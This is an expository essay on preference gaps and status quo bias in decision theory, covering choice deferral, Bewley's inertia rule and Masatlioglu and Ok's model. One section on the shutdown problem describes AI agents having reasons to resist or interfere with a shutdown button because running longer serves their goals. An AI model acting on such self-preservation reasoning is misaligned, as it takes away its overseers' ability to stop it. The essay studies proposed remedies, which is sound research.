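# Deferring a choice and keeping the default as evidence of indecisiveness, in people and in artificial agents

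## Preference, indifference and indecisiveness

Economists and decision theorists call an agent indecisive when there are two options it cannot rank, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. Textbook models of choice exclude such agents by assuming that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. On that basis, they assign each option a number, called its utility, and describe choice as taking the available option with the highest utility. Since the early 1960s, a smaller body of work has examined what remains of the theory without that assumption. For the past two decades, part of this work has dealt with how someone who only observes an agent's choices could tell that it is indecisive. The same question now arises for artificial agents, because some researchers think that a particular kind of indecisiveness would make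 an AI system easier to switch off.

### Four ways to compare two options

Preference, indifference and indecisiveness can all be defined in terms of weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≿ y, when it considers x at least as good as y. For any pair of options, there are four possible cases: only x ≿ y holds, only y ≿ x holds, both hold, or neither holds. The table follows the standard definitions, as given by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) in *The shutdown problem*.

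| x ≿ y | y ≿ x | The agent has |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a strict preference for x (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | a strict preference for y (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | indifference (x ~ y) |
| no | no | a preference gap |

Thornley calls a preference gap a "preferential gap", and other authors call it incomparability. An agent with at least one preference gap is indecisive, which means the same as having incomplete preferences.

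The last two rows are easy to confuse because the agent lacks a strict preference in both, but they differ in what happens when one option changes slightly. Take a woman choosing between renting a dark flat five minutes from her work and a bright one forty minutes away. Suppose first that she is indifferent, and that the landlord of the near flat then takes £10 a month off the rent. The near flat was exactly as good as the bright one and has now improved, so it must now be better. This follows from transitivity (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z) and holds for any improvement, however small.

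Suppose that she has a preference gap. She is glad of the £10 but still cannot rank the two flats, though £300 might be enough for her to do so. This is why experimenters add a small bonus to one option to test for indifference. The same case shows that preference gaps, unlike indifference, are not transitive. The renter cannot rank the light flat against the near flat at either the old rent or the new one, yet she prefers the near flat at the new rent to the same flat at the old rent. If a lack of preference always meant equal utility, both versions of the near flat would have the same utility as the light flat, and therefore the same as each other.

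The completeness axiom rules all this out by requiring that, for every pair of options, x ≿ y or y ≿ x, or both. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to the standard theory of choice under risk that drops this axiom. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. Like the other axioms, it is inaccurate about real people, but he also found it "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how a rational person should be.

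An example in *Reason and Justice*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), supports the normative half of that doubt. Terrorists threaten both to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, killing nobody, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can stop one of the two. He may think it through as far as anybody could and still be unable to judge either rescue at least as good as the other. In that case the gap is the conclusion of his reasoning, and Sen calls it assertive. A tentative gap is one that more information or thought might close. The difference matters for detecting gaps from behaviour, because waiting has an obvious purpose when a gap is tentative, but much less when it is assertive.

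Whether real people violate completeness depends on what "preference" means. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count someone as preferring a to b only if the attraction is stable over a reasonable period and under irrelevant changes in how the question is asked. By that standard, people often violate completeness. In one experiment they describe, psychologists asked people about two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people instead gave the figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the complete one.

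Cailloux and Destercke take reversals like this to show that many people have no clear preference to report. That conclusion depends largely on how one defines a clear preference. A sceptic could say that the subjects had a complete but different ranking under each way of asking.

### What a forced choice hides

Suppose the renter must take one of the two flats today, and she takes the near one. She would do so if she preferred it, but she might also do so if she were indifferent or had a preference gap. The economist Eric Danan (2005) makes the general point in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that an indecisive person's choice from {x, y} is always one the same person could have made with complete preferences.

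Repeating the question helps only partly. If she takes the near flat on some days and the light flat on others, she probably has no firm and stable preference, but she could be indifferent rather than indecisive.

It is not foolish to choose between options one has not ranked. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) used the term "decisional inescapability" to describe how a choice may have to be made before judgement is complete. Buridan's ass, a donkey that could not work out which of two haystacks was better, starved between them, and Sen remarks that it should have gone to either. A sensible indecisive agent would do so, and to an observer it would then look like an agent that had made up its mind.

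Treating such picks as verdicts causes practical problems. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes this point about methods that infer people's decision rules from pairs of cases. They give a forced answer from someone who is torn or indifferent the same weight as a decisive one. But anyone seeking agreement among several people should treat conflict and indifference differently, because someone who is indifferent has room to give way, while someone who is torn faces a morally hard question.

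In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, the economist Georgios Gerasimou (2021) gives a small example of how indifference alone can lead to a worse outcome. Anna wants her community to plant trees, while Basel and Cora would be equally happy with trees or a playground. If each must name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground. It then wins by two votes to one, which leaves Anna worse off and nobody better off.

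The obvious remedy is to let people choose more than one option. Gerasimou did this in a laboratory experiment with 138 people, who saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could tick as many items as they liked. Anyone who ticked everything on the menu drawn for payment received a random item from it, so ticking everything was unwise for a person who thought some items worse than others. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to utility maximisation, and 83% of those 100 had at least one indifference among their recovered preferences. But the argument that the ticks are truthful depends on people having complete preferences. Someone unable to compare two gift-card pairs could tick both just as readily, so multiple ticks show that a strict preference is missing but don't distinguish indifference from indecisiveness.

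### Best options, undominated options and consistency

For an agent with gaps, the advice to take the best option is ambiguous. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and undominated if the agent strictly prefers nothing on the menu to it. Sen calls these options "optimal" and "maximal". The renter now also considers a third flat, the dear flat, which is next door to the near one and identical except that it costs £10 a month more. She prefers the near flat to the dear flat, and she has a gap between the light flat and each of them. Among the three, the near flat and the light flat are both undominated, but neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other. If the light flat is no longer available, the near flat is best. Every best option is undominated, and the converse holds when preferences are complete and transitive, which is why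 textbooks can ignore the distinction.

Sen holds that an undominated option is good enough for reasoned choice. A known danger of this view is that a series of swaps can leave someone worse off. The renter could swap the near flat for the light one, having no preference against the swap, and later swap the light one for the dear one for the same reason. She would then be paying £10 a month more for what she had at the start. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2016) cites this sort of manipulation as a reason for an agent to take an option only when it is best.

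To compare such agents, economists use a choice correspondence, a rule C that assigns to each menu A the set C(A) of options the agent would be willing to take from it. If the agent would be willing to take either x or y, both are in C(A). In most theories, C(A) must contain at least one option. Gerasimou allows C(A) to be empty and interprets an empty set as the agent taking nothing.

The usual test of consistency for these records is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP). The axiom requires that if an agent chooses x over y in one menu, it never chooses y from a menu where x is available. Formally, if x is in C(A), y is in A but not in C(A), and y is in C(B), then x is not in B.

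An agent that settles for undominated options can break WARP. From all three flats, the renter would accept the near one or the light one, but not the dear one. From the light and dear flats alone, she would accept either. So she is willing to choose the dear flat when the light one is available, even though she accepts the light flat and rejects the dear one when choosing from all three. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would not do this. If it were indifferent between the light and dear flats and preferred the near flat to the dear one, it would also prefer the near flat to the light one, and so would not choose the light flat from all three.

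In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) challenge the common belief that revealed preferences must be complete. They show that if the theory relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness using a series of forced choices across menus, though not from a single forced choice. Violations of WARP are somewhat fragile evidence of indecisiveness, because people also break WARP by mistake or because the menu itself sways them. An agent that accepts only best options, and otherwise takes nothing, never breaks WARP, so its indecisiveness appears only if the observer lets it decline.

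### Three signatures

Economists have looked for behaviour that would show a gap more directly, and three patterns, here called signatures, have had most of the attention:

- Choice deferral: the agent takes none of the available options when it is free to decline.
- Costly postponement: the agent gives something up in order to commit later rather than now.
- Inertia: the agent leaves the status quo, the option it ends up with if it does nothing, only for an option that it strictly prefers.

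Deferral and inertia can look alike, since in both the agent does nothing. Gerasimou distinguishes them with an example of two people considering the same insurance policies. One already has a policy and keeps it, in effect choosing a particular option that may be as good as any on the list. The other has no policy and remains uninsured, which may well be worse than having any of the policies on offer.

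A preference gap is a fact about how an agent ranks things, so an observer needs an assumption to infer one from any of these patterns of behaviour. For postponement, Danan explicitly assumes that a person is indecisive between x and y if and only if that person strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing now to either. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies an agent with a similar rule, "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open."

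Both halves of Danan's "if and only if" are open to question. Ashraf, whose gap is assertive, might see nothing to gain by waiting, and a person with a complete ranking might wait because they expect useful information.

Deferral and inertia, the other two signatures, need similar assumptions. Gerasimou notes that people decline to choose when every option is poor or when there are too many to examine, so deferral is evidence of a gap in preference only when the options are good enough and few enough. Inertia is evidence of a gap only if the agent treats "not better" as a reason to stay, as in Bewley's rule (keep the status quo unless something is better on every view), and if the agent isn't staying out of habit or to avoid the trouble of switching.

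### The shutdown problem

Interest in preference gaps in artificial agents comes mostly from an engineering puzzle called the shutdown problem. As Thornley states it, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition makes this hard, since an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) prefers a version that covers any request to shut down and lets the agent bring about such a request. His reason is that an agent heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

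Completeness matters here because indifference is fragile, in that improving either option ends it. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Each run is short or long and yields zero to five facts, and between runs of equal length the agent prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and the same on every menu, each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. The agent is then indifferent in at most six pairs and has a preference in at least thirty, and each preference may give it a reason to interfere with the button.

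Preference gaps persist when one option improves slightly, so researchers have proposed them as a solution to the problem of agents resisting shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show the problem to be hard in the most important cases, where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance. On this view, understanding where resistance to shutdown comes from and how far it extends would help people judge whether that loss is worth accepting.

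## Bewley's rule: keep the status quo unless something is better on every view

Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) built inertia into a formal theory of choice under uncertainty. Bewley started from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, an agent knows the chances or can work them out, as with a roulette wheel. Under uncertainty it can't, as with the chance that a new kind of business will fail. The standard theory gives the agent one exact probability for every event in both cases. Bewley dropped the completeness axiom, which lets the agent have a range of probabilities instead.

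### A set of probabilities in place of one

The theory concerns acts, which are options whose results depend on facts the agent does not yet know. The agent has a utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions over those facts. It prefers act f to act g when f has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set:

f ≻ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in Π

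If some distributions favour f and others favour g, the agent cannot rank them. Rigotti and Shannon (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* that if preferences are complete, the set contains a single distribution and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose a shopkeeper can do nothing and get £0, or take a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and loses £8 if it does not. He thinks the chance of rain, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6 and cannot narrow it further. We assume utility equals money for sums this small. The bet is then worth 10p − 8(1 − p), or 18p − 8, which ranges from −£0.80 to £2.80. Doing nothing is always worth £0, so he cannot rank the two. The table also includes a mirror bet, which pays £10 if tomorrow is dry and loses £8 if it rains.

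| Offer | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.6 | Choice when the status quo is £0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain bet | −£0.80 | £2.80 | refuse |
| Mirror bet | £2.80 | −£0.80 | refuse |
| Rain bet plus a sure £0.50 | −£0.30 | £3.30 | refuse |
| Rain bet plus a sure £1 | £0.20 | £3.80 | accept |
| Both bets together | £2 | £2 | accept |

Someone who cared only about expected money and had a single probability p for rain would refuse the rain bet only if p were at most 4/9, and the mirror bet only if p were at least 5/9. Since p can't meet both conditions, that person would accept at least one of the bets. A strong dislike of losses could still explain refusing both, so the refusals don't prove that he has a gap.

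The bonuses show that he is not indifferent. A second shopkeeper who puts the chance of rain at exactly 4/9 values the rain bet at £0, so one extra penny would make her take it. The first shopkeeper turns down the bet even with a £0.50 bonus, and would do so with any bonus up to £0.80. But he would also turn it down with a £0.50 bonus if he preferred having no bet. To rule that out, an observer can start him with the rain bet and offer to cancel it. Someone who preferred no bet would cancel, but he keeps the bet because at p = 0.6 it is worth £2.80.

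*Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) turns this two-way comparison into a price test. The shopkeeper would have to be paid at least £0.80 to take the bet, and at least £2.80 to give it up. He cannot rank the bet against any sure sum between −£0.80 and £2.80. If his preferences were complete, that interval would shrink to a single price.

Indifference almost vanishes in this model. To be indifferent between the rain bet and a sure sum, the shopkeeper would have to find them equal at every p from 0.4 to 0.6, which is impossible because the bet's value rises with p. Gerasimou's *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences* proves more generally that if the set of probabilities is rich enough ("fully-dimensional"), the agent is never indifferent between two different monetary acts. So an observer who already knew that an agent fitted Bewley's model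 could treat any missing preference between such acts as a gap, without the bonus test, which is for observers who don't know that.

### Why inertia is a separate assumption

The last column of the table follows from the others only with inertia, which Bewley added as a further assumption. The definition of preference implies only that neither the rain bet nor £0 is better than the other, so the shopkeeper could take the bet, and he refuses because of inertia. In the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the central problem is to make inertia precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley gives three versions of the assumption.

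Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, explain that people in a market have to buy something, so without Bewley's inertia rule, a person with incomplete preferences might switch from what they own to a plan they cannot compare with it. They call this "unmotivated betting", and the rule excludes it.

Agents can also act on the same gap in other ways. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) studies agents that find some acts too complicated to compare. A cautious agent judges an unclear act by a lower bound on its value, and a reckless one by an upper bound. In the rain example, a cautious shopkeeper would value the bet at −£0.80 and refuse it, while a reckless one would value it at £2.80 and take it. A third shopkeeper might settle on p = 0.5, value the bet at £1 and also take it.

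The cautious shopkeeper and the inert one both refuse the bet here, but they act differently when the bet is the status quo. The cautious one then gives it up, because a sure £0 is better than his worst case, and the inert one keeps it. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) describes a relevant experiment by Roca and colleagues (2006), who gave each subject an option and then offered to exchange it for another. Subjects tended to keep what they had even when its odds were unknown and the odds of the alternatives were known. This is evidence against caution as the whole explanation, since people usually prefer known odds when they choose from scratch. It is weaker evidence for gaps in preferences, because people who are simply attached to what they own would do the same.

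The two rules also affect markets differently. Dana and Riedel consider people whose individual incomes are unpredictable but whose total income is fixed, so that they could fully insure one another. Cautious agents do so if they share at least one probability distribution. Inert agents insure against known risks, but if the uncertainty is large enough, they do not fully insure against it. Each inert agent refuses the trade because they have at least one optimistic view on which their own uncertain income is better than the insured one.

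### Mandler's defence of staying put

The economist Michael Mandler has done the most to argue that inertia can be a rational policy. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) proposes that people's preferences are fixed but incomplete, so keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest and there is no reason to expect it to fade. Many behavioural economists instead explain attachment to the status quo by letting preferences change with what people own. Mandler objects that this treats one person with two different endowments as two different people, so nobody can judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off.

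The argument from self-interest rests on sequences of swaps like the renter's. The shopkeeper, for example, could swap a sure 50p for the rain bet, then swap the bet for £0, and end up 50p worse off for certain. Inertia blocks the first swap. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, the philosopher Toby Handfield also considers keeping the status quo a reasonable rule of thumb for people whose options are incommensurate in value.

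In the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler (2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent that accepts every offer it strictly prefers, and declines every swap it cannot rank, never ends up with something worse than another trading strategy would have given it. The proof is short when offers arrive one at a time and do not depend on what the agent holds. (*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on agents with incomplete preferences, assumes trades of this form, from "whatever you have now" to a named item.) Under inertia, the agent prefers each new holding to the one before. Suppose it preferred some offer x to its final holding. By transitivity, it would also have preferred x to whatever it held when x was offered, so it would have accepted x and later given it up only for something it preferred. Its final holding would then be x or something it prefers to x, which contradicts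 the assumption.

The guarantee can fail when the result of a trade depends on what the agent already holds. Suppose the shopkeeper declines the rain bet and someone then offers him the mirror bet. He declines that too and ends with £0, although taking both would have given him £2 whatever the weather. For this reason, Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, describe the result in Mandler (2005), *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, as one about "simple" choice environments. They also note that Bewley combines inertia with the assumption that the agent's actions follow an undominated programme. A shopkeeper who knew that both offers were coming could compare whole plans and see that taking both beats refusing both, but one who did not expect the second offer would not be protected in this way.

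An agent can also avoid loss without inertia. If the shopkeeper settles on p = 0.5 and sticks to it, he values the rain bet at £1. He would swap £0.50 for the bet, refuse to swap the bet for £0, and never end up worse off. Mandler calls refusing unranked swaps the simplest way for an agent to stay safe, which is a weaker claim than that rationality requires it. A sensible agent with preference gaps may therefore show no inertia.

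Mandler also uses the theory to explain why people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An agent that makes a change only if it is better on every view can save effort by checking only the view least favourable to the change. For the shopkeeper, that view is p = 0.4 when he considers taking on the rain bet and p = 0.6 when he considers giving it up. This way of calculating explains the difference between his two prices without assuming that losses hurt more than gains please. The two explanations differ when the outcomes are certain. An agent that keeps its status quo only because of gaps in its preferences will always swap £5 for £5.01, while one that dislikes parting with what it has might not.

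### Reading gaps from sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses the harm that inertia prevents to define a preference gap. The paper starts from an agent's strict preferences and considers which sequences of trades are safe. Trading never leads to a worse outcome when the agent is indifferent between the options, but it can when the agent cannot rank them. Like Danan, Mandler finds that a one-shot choice cannot distinguish the two cases.

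Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, restates the test in two equivalent ways. An agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same things are better than each and the same things are worse than each. Equivalently, the agent is indifferent if swapping one option for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into one that takes the agent from a better option to a worse one.

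By the first version, the shopkeeper has a gap between the rain bet and £0, because a sure £0.50 is better than £0 but not better than the bet. She also has a gap by the second version, because swapping £0.50 for the bet does no harm in itself, but then swapping the bet for £0 makes the sequence harmful. The second shopkeeper, who puts the chance of rain at 4/9, has no gap by either version. For her, anything better than £0 is also better than the bet, so she would never swap £0.50 for the bet.

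An agent that follows Bewley's rule never completes a harmful sequence, so an observer can't apply this test by waiting for one. The observer can use the agent's refusals to switch instead. Under inertia, when f and g are the only options, the agent leaves g for f exactly when it prefers f to g. An observer who can choose the agent's starting point could therefore recover its strict preferences pair by pair and apply the first version of the test. But this works only if the agent isn't staying put out of habit.

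### Where the status quo comes from

Bewley's rule needs a status quo, but the theory does not supply one. Sometimes the candidate is obvious. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment, which a new treatment has to beat on every view. But suppose the shopkeeper has a standing order with a bookmaker that places the rain bet every day unless he cancels it. If the status quo is what happens when he does nothing, he keeps betting. If it is his wealth before any bet, he cancels. His beliefs and tastes are the same either way, so his choice depends on how the status quo is defined.

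Models of markets usually take the status quo to be whatever each person owns at the start. Dana and Riedel find that without inertia, an economy of people with incomplete preferences usually has infinitely many equilibria, many of which give people plans they cannot compare with what they began with. Inertia rules those out by requiring everyone who trades to prefer the result to what they began with.

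Chambers and Melkonyan try to derive the status quo instead. They imagine isolated farmers with identical land, each deciding how to prepare for wet and dry years before any chance to trade. One may invest in irrigation while another does not. Each plan can be best under some probability in the farmers' common set, and a continuum of plans may meet this test, with none preferred to another. So the derivation narrows the range of possible starting points without selecting one. In models with fixed endowments, inertia often stops people with the same preferences from betting with each other, but these farmers can gain from such bets because they may have started from different plans.

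The order in which an agent meets its options can also create a status quo. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, by the economist Xiaosheng Mu (2021), models an agent that works through a list and keeps its current choice whenever it cannot compare that choice with the next item. Given a list containing £0, a sure £0.50 and the rain bet, the shopkeeper ends with the £0.50 or the bet, depending on the order. The order can determine which undominated option he gets, but it cannot leave him with a dominated one, such as the £0.

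Some explanations for keeping the default don't require gaps in a person's preferences. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, observe that the choice of a default may carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly assume that the default contribution is the one most people choose. This explanation is fairly easy to test, because telling people that the default was picked at random should remove this effect but not inertia caused by gaps. Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, discusses the view that it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist. Someone who holds that view could have a complete ranking that gives extra weight to existing things.

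Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and inertia and derives how the agent behaves. Ortoleva works in the opposite direction, assuming a bias towards the status quo, with axioms partly adapted from Masatlioglu and Ok, and deriving the set of probabilities. Ortoleva's agent has a separate ranking for each possible status quo and another for when there is none. It also uses this last ranking to choose in a case that Bewley's rule leaves open, where the rain bet plus £1 and a sure £1 both beat £0 but the shopkeeper cannot rank them against each other.

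In one version of the model, that ranking uses a single probability from inside the set. A shopkeeper of this kind might use p = 0.5 when he has no status quo, and so choose the bet over £0, yet keep £0 when he already has it. He could have a preference gap and use p = 0.5 to settle choices he cannot avoid. Or he could have a complete ranking but become timid when he has a status quo to give up. The model describes the same choices in both cases.

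## Choosing with a current option in hand: Masatlioglu and Ok's model and its rivals

*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) presents the model from which Ortoleva adapted some axioms. The model doesn't use probabilities, so it also covers options with certain results, such as jobs or flats. In one version, a person who keeps the current option behaves as if torn between several criteria. This may reflect a preference gap, but habit, loss aversion or fear of regret can produce much the same behaviour.

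The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser identified status quo bias in 1988. Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, recounts one of their cases, a large American pension plan for teachers. In the 1980s, members divided their contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds, loans and property, and could change the division every year at no cost. Almost half started with an equal split, and members hardly changed their divisions from year to year.

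Records like these can't show what the members would have chosen with no split already in place, but an experiment can measure choices both with and without a current option. In a 1989 study by Jack Knetsch, about half the participants who started with neither of two goods chose the first. When Knetsch gave others the first good and let them exchange it for the second, about 90% kept it.

### The model

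The data for the model are choices of this kind, from a menu with no status quo and from the same menu when the agent already holds one of the options. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, give a simpler set of axioms, equivalent to those of 2005 when the number of options is finite:

- Consistency: as long as the status quo stays the same, or there is none, the agent's choices obey WARP. Choices made under different status quos may conflict.
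- Status quo bias: if the agent would give up x for y when those are the only two options, it would choose only y if it held neither. And if it would choose y from a menu while holding x, it would choose only y from that menu while holding y.
- Status quo irrelevance: suppose the agent would never insist on keeping x against any selection of the other options, and strictly prefers at least one of them to x when it holds neither. Then holding x makes no difference to its choice.

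An agent that satisfies these axioms behaves as if it scored every option on several criteria, u₁ to uₖ. Without a status quo, it takes the option with the highest total score. If it holds x, it discards every option that scores below x on any criterion and takes the option with the highest total among the rest. If no other option remains, it keeps x. No two options have the same score on every criterion, so any other option that remains must score higher than x on at least one.

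Take a nurse who scores jobs on pay and free time.

| Job | Pay | Free time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| School | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Clinic | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If she has no job, she takes the hospital job. If she already works at the clinic, the hospital job fails on free time and the school job passes on both criteria, so she moves to the school. Her old job affects which new job she chooses, even though she leaves it. A fixed bonus for her current job could not have this effect. It might keep her at the clinic, but if she left she would go to the hospital.

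The irrelevance axiom does not apply here because she would keep the clinic job if the hospital job were the only alternative. If the hospital raised its free time to 5, both offers would beat the clinic job on the criteria, and she would choose the hospital, as she would if she were unemployed.

Masatlioglu and Ok acknowledge that this axiom may be too strong. They imagine someone who works in New York and would certainly leave for either a job in Boston or one in San Diego. The New York job could still affect which of the two looks better, perhaps by making Boston more appealing as another big East Coast city. The direct evidence they cite is fairly favourable to the axiom. In three treatments of an experiment by Masatlioglu and Uler, between 75% and 85% of subjects satisfied it.

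### Whether staying put reveals a gap

The nurse's refusal to leave the clinic for the hospital looks like indecisiveness, since one job pays better and the other gives her more free time. When she has no job, though, she ranks all three without difficulty. Masatlioglu and Ok describe such a person as maximising utility under a psychological constraint imposed by the status quo, and they call this bounded rationality. But her choices, like those of Ortoleva's shopkeeper, could also come from a gap in her preferences that she resolves only when she has to.

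If a constraint is holding her back, a friend who moved her from the clinic to the hospital would be doing her a favour, but if she has a gap in her preferences, the friend could not say that the move had made her better off.

The theorem cannot settle this, because it fits even an agent that never leaves its status quo. The model represents such an agent with criteria that conflict over every pair of options. A nurse who stayed in every job out of habit would make the same choices, though she might never have compared any two jobs. Offering a plain improvement would reveal habit, as with the swap of £5 for £5.01, since a nurse who stays only because of gaps in her preferences would accept the clinic job at higher pay.

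A second test is to repeat an offer after she has moved. The 2013 paper also contains a looser model, with a weaker bias axiom, in which each status quo rules out some options but the exclusions need not be consistent with one another. In that model, the nurse could refuse the hospital job while at the clinic, move to the school, and later leave the school for the hospital. Conflicting criteria can't explain this sequence. They would require the school job to be at least as good as the clinic job on every criterion, and the hospital job at least as good as the school job. The hospital job would then have met the same standard against the clinic job at the start. So if she accepts the hospital job on the second offer, and her tastes have not changed, her first refusal did not come from a transitive ranking with gaps.

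The third test is to let the nurse decline both jobs. In Masatlioglu and Ok's framework, the agent always chooses something. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, extends the framework so that an agent with no status quo can take nothing, while an agent with one follows Bewley's rule. If the nurse can't rank the hospital and clinic jobs, she should keep whichever one she has, and put off choosing if she has neither. If she stays put when employed but picks the hospital at once when unemployed, a complete ranking with a constraint describes her better. The test works only if she can easily wait, since an indecisive person with rent to pay will take one of the jobs.

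Having something to lose may also create the doubt. In one version of Ortoleva's model, the agent has two sets of probabilities, a smaller one inside a larger one. It leaves its status quo only for something better under every probability in the larger set, and makes its other choices by the worst case in the smaller set. Suppose the shopkeeper's larger set puts the chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6, and the smaller one between 0.45 and 0.55. With no status quo, he values the rain bet at £0.10, its average payoff at p = 0.45, and takes it over £0. If he already has the £0, he also considers p = 0.4, at which the bet loses £0.80 on average, and he refuses, so he has a gap only when he has a status quo.

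Ortoleva shows that this could mislead an economist studying a financial market. Investors whose status quo is a safe asset demand a higher return before they buy an uncertain one, even if they do not mind risk itself. An economist who ignored the status quo would conclude that they strongly disliked risk.

### Rival explanations and what would separate them

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave several explanations for the bias. The encyclopedia entry *Status quo bias* lists loss aversion, past commitments, sunk costs, cognitive dissonance, regret avoidance and a wish to feel in control, none of which requires a preference gap.

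Loss aversion means that losses from a reference point weigh more than equal gains. Suppose each point the nurse loses counts three times as much as a point she gains. From the clinic, the hospital job is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the school job 1 + 1 = 2. She moves to the school, as in Masatlioglu and Ok's model. But she would also move to the hospital if it were the only offer, while the nurse in their model would stay at the clinic. Offering each job separately can therefore distinguish the two models, at least for moderate loss aversion. If losses counted five times as much as gains, the loss-averse nurse would also refuse the hospital job, but she would accept it if its pay rose enough, whereas an agent in Masatlioglu and Ok's model whose criteria were pay and free time would refuse it at any pay.

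That last test is less decisive than it looks, because the model infers the criteria from choices. If the nurse takes the hospital job once it pays 12, an economist can still fit the model by using criteria other than pay and free time. Masatlioglu and Ok regard this flexibility as an advantage, since loss-aversion models need the relevant dimensions specified in advance, and in a job search nobody knows them. They also note that loss aversion implies people ask more to give up a good than they would pay for it, whereas an agent in their model can favour the status quo without any gap between the two prices.

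A fixed cost of moving cannot explain the nurse's choice, because it lowers the value of the hospital and school jobs equally. *Costly switching from a status quo* (2018) lets the cost depend on both the option the agent leaves and the one it moves to. If moving to the school costs 1 point and moving to the hospital costs 4, the nurse again chooses the school. An experimenter then cannot tell costs from gaps by looking at her choices among jobs, and has to remove the costs, for example by making people fill in the same form whether they keep or switch. This equalizes the effort, but it does not remove any discomfort people feel about change itself.

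*Limited attention and status quo bias* (Dean, Kibris and Masatlioglu, 2017) makes a more distinctive prediction. A person who always notices the option they hold, but overlooks some of the others when there are many, may leave the status quo when the menu is short and keep it when the menu is long. The consistency axiom rules this out. If the nurse leaves the clinic for the school, she may choose a different job when ten more are added to the list, but she cannot go back to choosing the clinic. The same encyclopedia entry cites Dean and colleagues for the claim that the bias is more likely when people face too many options. If people keep the status quo more often as the list grows, at least some of that is due to something other than the gaps in this model.

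Defaults can also carry information, as Gilboa and Wang (2018) argue for pensions in *Rational Status Quo*. Their agent keeps its current choice as long as the theory that this choice is best explains the evidence well enough compared with every rival theory. On this account, if some piece of news makes an employee leave the default pension plan, more news of exactly the same kind cannot bring her back, so such a return would be evidence against the informational explanation. Telling people that the default is random is still the simpler test.

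Regret is harder to remove. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered a small payment to anyone who would exchange their ticket for another. Fewer than half agreed, although over 90% did when they had pens instead. Control experiments ruled out several other explanations, including that the students overestimated their own ticket's chances or had become attached to it. The remaining explanation is that someone who gives up a ticket may later learn that it won, which cannot happen with a pen. If both tickets had the same known chance of winning, the payment would make the exchange better on every view, so a gap of Bewley's kind cannot explain the refusals.

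### Sautua's attempt to separate regret from indecisiveness

The economist Santiago Sautua used this difference between known and unknown odds to measure the two causes separately. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (Sautua, 2017), participants were randomly given one of two gambles, which they could keep or exchange for the other plus a small bonus. For some participants the two gambles had the same known odds, and for others the odds of both were equally unknown.

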